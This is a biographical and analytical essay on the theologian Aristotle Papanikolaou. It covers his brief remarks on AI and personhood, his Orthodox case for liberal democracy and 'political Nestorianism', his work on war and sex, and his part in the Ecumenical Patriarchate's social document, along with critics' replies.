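Papanikolaou's first known contribution on AI dates from the spring of 1998, within weeks of his doctorate. From 30 April to 2 May, MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Boston Theological Institute, a consortium of theology schools, sponsored a conference on how AI affects Jewish and Christian ideas of personhood. Papanikolaou lists himself as a speaker and a member of its advisory committee. His paper, "Ekstasis, Hypostasis, and Kenosis: Trinitarian Understandings of Personhood", evidently dealt with the ideas he later developed. The title does not mention machines, and he lists no published version, so it is unclear what he said about them. He has belonged to the Greek Orthodox Archdiocese's advisory committee on science and technology since 2000, but no publication on his curriculum vitae has AI in its title.

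He spoke on the subject again on 31 October 2025, at a two-day conference at Hellenic College Holy Cross in Brookline, where he had studied and taught. The conference was organised by the Orthodox Observer, the Archdiocese's news service. *Do the divine and digital intersect?*, the Observer's programme, allotted 90 minutes to his three-speaker panel, "Christian Personhood and AI". Other speakers at the conference included Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, and Yannis Papakonstantinou, a Google Cloud engineer, who advised the audience to "worry and prepare", according to Orthodoxy in America, a website that reposts the Observer's articles.

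In a notice on Orthodoxy in America before his talk, Papanikolaou said he would discuss how AI challenges the Orthodox idea that relationships make a person unique and free, and whether that theology can respond to the challenge.

The fullest account of the talk is a short news report on Orthodoxy in America. He spoke of a "self-evident human longing for uniqueness and freedom". He said that depersonalizing people means making them "non-unique and unfree" while subjecting them to extreme oppression. He had said almost exactly the same thing in Sydney about the camps and gulags. He then asked whether AI can relate to us as "irreducibly unique creatures", and what people will "feed AI" if they have not yet worked out how to love. Finally, he asked whether this failure is the ultimate threat that will allow AI to depersonalize us "and thus to exterminate the ...".

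He raised all of this as questions and did not predict human extinction. His earlier work helps explain why he asked them. If people become unique through relationships, the kind of relationship they can have with a machine matters a great deal. An AI system can store someone's name, history and preferences, but a patient with Alzheimer's can forget all of these and still be unique in Papanikolaou's sense, because others love her as herself. In his theology, love involves going out of oneself, and it is hard to see how a machine could do that unless it were a person. This suggests that his answer should be no, but he is not known to have given one.

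The question about what people will "feed AI" fits his view that people have to learn to love. Developers train AI systems largely on material people have produced, so a system could learn human contempt along with human knowledge. The camps probably explain why he links depersonalizing to extermination, since oppressors who deny that their victims are unique may find it easier to kill them.

Even so, lovelessness is probably not the whole danger. A society of loving people could still build an AI system that causes mass death because its developers gave it the wrong goals by mistake. Papanikolaou may have had doubts too, because he asked whether lovelessness was "really" the ultimate threat.

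Other speakers were more definite. John Chryssavgis, one of the drafters of the declaration on the "Russian world", warned about discrimination, corporate greed and machines that decide "whom to bomb". Gayle Woloschak, a professor of radiation oncology, argued that AI is a product of human creativity and that people cannot simply dismiss it. Eve Tibbs, a theologian, said that AI "cannot love". Papanikolaou's theory gives him strong reasons to agree with her, but the report doesn't quote him saying so. Chryssavgis has since gone further at a church panel, where he called algorithmic innovation a form of idolatry (Huffington Institute, 2026).

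Papanikolaou's known remarks on AI are brief. No full text or recording of the 2025 talk is known, nor is any statement on AI from 2026. He has taken no known position on how governments should regulate AI or whether a machine could be a person.

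## What does he argue about democracy, human rights and disputes in the Church?

Papanikolaou bases his politics on the same belief as his theology of the person, that God made human beings for communion with God, which they reach by learning to love. In *The Mystical as Political*, Papanikolaou (2012) concludes that Orthodox Christians should support liberal democracy, in particular religious freedom, human rights and the separation of church and state. Many Orthodox bishops and theologians disagree. Most Orthodox Christians have lived under emperors, sultans or communists for much of their history, and few Orthodox theologians had written about democracy at length before him.

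### From theosis to democracy

The fullest account of his reasoning comes from a critic. Kyrlezhev, in *Mystical Politics as Contradictio in Adjecto*, reviewed the book as a member of the Russian Orthodox Church's biblical and theological commission. As he presents it, the argument has five steps:

1. God created all human beings for theosis, or divine-human communion.
2. They move towards it by keeping the commandment to love God and their neighbours. Asceticism, the Orthodox tradition of spiritual discipline, is how people learn to do this, so it is for all Christians and not only for monks.
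3. Neighbours include strangers, and politics is largely about how people treat strangers. Politics is therefore an ascetic practice too.
4. Nobody can love God under compulsion, so a society that leaves room for theosis must also leave room for people who refuse it.
5. Christians who practise politics in this way will help to create something like a liberal democracy. By this he means a society whose common good includes equality, both social and economic, and freedom, including freedom of religion.

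Papanikolaou calls the political community "one of the many deserts", comparing it to the desert where the early monks went to fight demons. He makes the comparison because he thinks people are never more tempted to demonize their neighbours than in politics.

Papanikolaou doesn't want the state to become a church. In the Eucharist, Christians are supposed to treat every person as irreplaceable, and he thinks no government can make citizens love one another like this. It can protect their uniqueness in a more limited way, through human rights. But he thinks rights alone are not enough, and he expects freedom and equality to collapse unless citizens also have some idea of a common good, which they can debate and revise.

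He also argues that Orthodox thinkers have drawn two different political conclusions from theosis. Some, such as Eusebius of Caesarea, who praised the emperor Constantine, accepted almost any government that favoured the Orthodox faith and a Christian culture. Papanikolaou sides with those, including the Russian thinkers Vladimir Soloviev and Sergius Bulgakov, who came to see the separation of church and state as a liberation for the Church.

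Papanikolaou uses the phrase "Non-Radical Orthodoxy" in his subtitle to reply to Radical Orthodoxy, a movement of mostly Anglican and Catholic theologians who reject the idea of a neutral secular sphere. John Milbank, one of its leaders, is a main target of the book. Papanikolaou also argues against the Catholic theologian William Cavanaugh and the Orthodox ethicist Vigen Guroian, who in his view treat the Church's life around the Eucharist as incompatible with liberal democracy.

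### What the critics say

Kyrlezhev objects first to the way Papanikolaou uses asceticism. He says that hermits went into the desert to be alone with God and to get away from strangers, and that being open to God does not make someone open to everyone else. This is a fair description of some hermits, but Kyrlezhev admits that the commandment to love one's neighbour still applied to them, and Papanikolaou needs only that commandment for his argument.

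His other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that even if Christians should practise love in politics, this doesn't tell them which political system to support. Christians have used similar principles to defend authoritarian governments, he says, and love is a demand on individuals that no state can organise itself around. He suspects that Papanikolaou started from the American system he lives under and then looked for a theology to fit it.

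Papanikolaou can reply that love must be free, which is a good reason to oppose a state that punishes unbelief. But this is a better argument for religious freedom than for democracy as a whole, since a king could tolerate every religion without holding an election. Papanikolaou's emphasis on equality helps fill this gap, because people who all deserve respect have some claim to a say in their government. However, his definition of liberal democracy is so general that it leaves out elections, parties and courts.

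Guroian makes a similar complaint in *Godless Theosis*, a hostile review in First Things. He says democracy is an arrangement of institutions and laws that people have fought over for centuries, not a "political space" filled with abstract principles. But he is more concerned about the Church. He says Papanikolaou never mentions baptism, and that calling theosis "divine-human communion" turns a life of prayer and sacraments into something any democratic society could provide. Leaving out baptism is a real weakness in a book about theosis. Still, Guroian goes too far when he accuses Papanikolaou of consecrating the liberal state, because Papanikolaou repeatedly distinguishes the political community from the Church.

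Guroian also disputes the history. He says that Bulgakov preferred American democracy to Russian autocracy because it gave the Church more freedom, but also warned that separating church and state had bad effects. Guroian adds that Papanikolaou misrepresents him, and quotes an earlier book of his own, which said that the Church should help to keep democracies honest.

Guroian is most alarmed by a passage in which Papanikolaou says that the recognition of diversity "must be enforced" if people don't accept it voluntarily. He asks whether this would let the state coerce a church that refuses to recognise same-sex marriage. A law can ban discrimination by employers without forcing a church to bless anyone's marriage, but the passage Guroian quotes doesn't make that distinction. Papanikolaou does not seem to have replied to either reviewer directly.

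Other readers were much more favourable. A reviewer in the *Journal of Church and State*, quoted on University of Notre Dame Press's page for *The Mystical as Political*, called the book "a profound achievement in political theology". Even Kyrlezhev called it groundbreaking and expected other Orthodox theologians to use it as a starting point. A Greek translation, titled *The Politics of Theosis*, came out in Volos in 2016, and a Russian one in Kyiv in 2021.

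### Political Nestorianism and Christian secularism

Papanikolaou's best-known phrase in these debates is "political Nestorianism". Nestorius was a fifth-century archbishop of Constantinople whose opponents accused him of dividing Christ into a divine person and a human one. In 451 the Council of Chalcedon taught that Christ is one person with two natures, neither separated nor mixed together. Papanikolaou thinks many Christians now make Nestorius's mistake in politics, by treating God and the secular world as enemies.

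He gives examples in *Political Nestorianism and the Politics of Theosis*, his 2015 essay for Public Orthodoxy. He says some American Christians see any concession on gay marriage, social justice or gun control as a victory for "godless liberalism", yet appeal to human rights, a liberal idea, when they don't want to pay for contraception or bake a cake for a gay wedding. He also criticizes the Russian Orthodox Church for setting its own version of human rights, which allows vague laws against blasphemy and "gay propaganda", against the West's. His less serious examples include the Church of Greece telling Orthodox Christians not to do yoga and the Greek Orthodox Archdiocese putting the word "men" back into its English translation of the creed. He later wrote separate essays on both.

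He thinks this attitude leads to the opposite mistake, "political monophysitism". Monophysitism is the belief that Christ has only one nature, with his humanity absorbed into his divinity. In politics, it means claiming a whole country or culture for Orthodoxy, so that the Church absorbs public life. He explains religious nationalism in traditionally Orthodox countries by arguing that people who see the secular world as an enemy have a reason to take it over.

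He calls his alternative "the politics of Chalcedon". He argues that Christians should ask what theosis requires of them when they meet people who don't share their beliefs. They should look for what is good in those people, welcome criticism, and publicly condemn violence against women, gay people and minorities. This would lead them to support what he calls "secularism-as-radical pluralism".

He has also called this position "Christian secularism", in lectures in Bosnia and Greece in 2018 and in later essays. He means that believers and unbelievers can all argue in public, that none of them controls the public space, and that Christians support this arrangement for Christian reasons. The phrase sounds like a contradiction because secularism often means keeping religion out of public life. His position lets him defend the separation of church and state while attacking those who separate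 God from politics, since a church can give up political power without treating the state as godless.

In *The Temptation Toward Dualisms and Monisms in Orthodox Theology*, Papanikolaou (2016) connects these political mistakes to older ones about God. Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop of Alexandria, insisted that Jesus was fully divine, because otherwise nobody could cross the gap between God and creation. Papanikolaou argues that the doctrine of the Trinity developed in answer to this kind of dualism, so no one who believes in the Trinity should divide the political world into the godly and the godless. He calls the link between the two kinds of dualism only "possible".

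He is right to be careful. The Council of Chalcedon was explaining how one person can be both divine and human, but no single person unites church and state, so Christians can't use its formula to decide how closely the two should work together. Calling opponents Nestorians, even half-seriously, can also encourage people to divide the world into friends and enemies of God, which the argument is meant to prevent.

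He developed these ideas in two chapters published in 2017. One, on Chalcedonian politics, has since appeared in Russian, including in a 2019 Moscow collection. The other, "Whose Public? Which Ecclesiology?", is in *Political Theologies in Orthodox Christianity*, which he edited with the sociologist Kristina Stoeckl and the Catholic ethicist Ingeborg Gabriel. The book's subtitle, *Common Challenges – Divergent Positions*, reflects the range of Orthodox views, of which his liberalism is only one.

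### War

Papanikolaou's work on war is the clearest example of how he does ethics. He asks what killing and the danger of being killed do to a person's ability to love, whereas Christians have usually asked when it is right to fight and whom soldiers may kill. In his view, war can undo the virtues that Maximus the Confessor thought people need in order to love. The title of his main essay on the subject, "The Ascetics of War: The Undoing and Redoing of Virtue", suggests that veterans can recover them.

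He defended this approach in a 2025 special issue of *Holy Wisdom-Holy Sophia*, a journal of St. Sophia Ukrainian Orthodox Theological Seminary. The Catholic ethicist John Berkman had argued that Christians need to distinguish legitimate killing in war from the murder of innocent people, because the idea of a war crime depends on that distinction. Papanikolaou asked what good such distinctions do, since a soldier can fight in a just war and still come home with trauma, and "trauma makes love difficult."

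This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a soldier with a clear conscience must be unharmed, but it doesn't answer Berkman well. Moral distinctions in war protect prisoners and civilians, who may live or die depending on whether soldiers accept those distinctions. Comforting soldiers is not their main purpose. Papanikolaou shows that the traditional questions leave out something important, but not that Christians can do without them.

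### Sex

He takes a similar approach to sex. Between 2016 and 2018 he gave lectures called "Sex and Theosis" in Oslo, Amsterdam and the United States, and he published an essay on sex, marriage and theosis in *The Wheel*, an Orthodox journal. He also lists himself as a co-principal investigator of a project on Orthodox identity and sexual diversity, for which the British Council gave $35,000 in 2018–19. He spoke on "A Theology of Sex" at the project's Oxford meeting in August 2019. His chapter of the same title is in *Orthodox Tradition and Human Sexuality* (2022), which he edited with Thomas Arentzen and Ashley Purpura.

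The Orthodox churches have traditionally taught that sex belongs only in marriage between a man and a woman. People can defend this teaching without being legalists. They can agree with Papanikolaou that asceticism teaches people to love, and add that limits on sexual desire are part of that training, as fasting is. They can also point out that the Church has centuries of experience with these limits, in monasteries and families, and argue that anyone who wants to change them should have to explain why.

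Starting from theosis changes the argument because a rule's defenders have to show that it helps people to love God and each other, not just that it exists. Some Orthodox Christians would say that faithful same-sex relationships pass this test, and others that only keeping to the traditional limits does. Theosis gives the two sides a common question but doesn't settle their disagreement.

### For the Life of the World

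Papanikolaou helped write *For the Life of the World* (2020), the Ecumenical Patriarchate's document on the Church's social teaching and the most official statement of this kind of theology. Patriarch Bartholomew appointed a commission to prepare it in June 2017, and the document lists Papanikolaou and Demacopoulos among the commission's twelve members. John Chryssavgis chaired the commission and edited the text with the theologian David Bentley Hart. The Patriarchate's synod approved it for publication in January 2020.

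Woloschak (2020), another member of the commission, explains in *For the Life of the World* that each scholar was responsible for particular sections and commented on the rest. She does not say which sections were Papanikolaou's. The drafters' statement that violence often makes love "difficult or even impossible" is very close to his own view, but Demacopoulos and others on the commission have also written about war.

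On war, the drafters condemn all violence but accept that people may sometimes have to use force, and they say defending the oppressed is often a moral obligation. They therefore make some of the distinctions that Papanikolaou questioned in his reply to Berkman.

It also has a section on science, technology and the natural world, from which Woloschak quotes a passage about medicine. The drafters say that Christians should bring healing wherever there is suffering, and recall that the early Church founded hospitals open to everyone and used the treatments then available. The passage treats medical technology as part of the Church's mission, but nothing connects Papanikolaou in particular with it.

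In the seminary journal, he said that the document came from asking what Christians would say about social issues "if we took theosis seriously", and that it was "as much about strategy as about content". The Russian Orthodox Church already had a social document, which he considers "theologically weak and full of cliches", and he worried that outsiders would take it for the teaching of all Orthodox Christians. He thought only a text connected with the Ecumenical Patriarchate could compete with it.

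His candour about strategy helps his critics. He holds an honour from the Patriarchate, and a defender of the Russian Church could say he is taking Constantinople's side in a struggle for influence. That is partly true, but it doesn't address his theological criticisms.

He accepts some criticism of the document. Elizabeth Phillips, an Anglican theologian, objected that the drafters discuss women mainly in connection with family life and expect any woman who has an abortion to acknowledge that she has taken an innocent life, even if she was raped or coerced. Papanikolaou agreed that on gender the document "reads as the same old patriarchy" and called the wording on abortion unfortunate. He still believes abortion involves spiritual damage, but he would have written about it more gently and without what he called a "legalistic and damaging notion of repentance".

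### Trump, racism, Russia and masculinity

In his shorter essays, he often responds quickly to events. He published "Being Christian During a Trump Presidency" on 11 November 2016, three days after the election. He wrote about racism from an Orthodox perspective in January 2018, and that October he spoke on a panel about Orthodox Christianity and the alt-right, a loose far-right movement. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, he wrote an essay on systemic racism and "the wrong side of history".

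Russia is his most persistent subject. In 2016 he lectured in Austria on the Russian Church's campaign for "traditional values", and in 2019 he spoke in Prague and New Hampshire on how Russia was "globalizing the culture wars". His criticism was sharper by 2025, when he said in the St. Sophia Ukrainian Orthodox Theological Seminary journal that the Russian Church works with American evangelicals to influence the United Nations and the World Council of Churches. He added that Russia had used the language of traditional values to help justify its attack on Ukraine. He also connects this with the growing number of American converts who assume that Orthodoxy goes with right-wing politics.

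AP reported on those converts in December 2025, in *Converts are finding Eastern Orthodoxy online*. Some of the influencers who attract young men to Orthodoxy present it as a masculine religion. Papanikolaou told the reporter that it was "completely wrong" to think that a particular kind of masculinity is part of Orthodox theology. He saw "no logic" in the idea that he would need to be masculine in that way to unite himself with God.

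Readers could easily attribute them to his co-director, because Demacopoulos (2025) wrote about the same trend that month in *The "Orthodoxy as Masculinity" Narrative*. Responding to a *New York Times* article, Demacopoulos accepted that there was "some truth" in its picture of an aggressive online culture of male converts.

Papanikolaou has a good theological case, since the Orthodox believe that God calls both women and men to theosis. But the influencers can point to the Church's all-male hierarchy. Dina Zingaro, who grew up Orthodox and was studying the tradition at Harvard Divinity School, told AP it was hard to deny that the hierarchy presents "a masculine image", even though much else in Orthodoxy contradicts that image.
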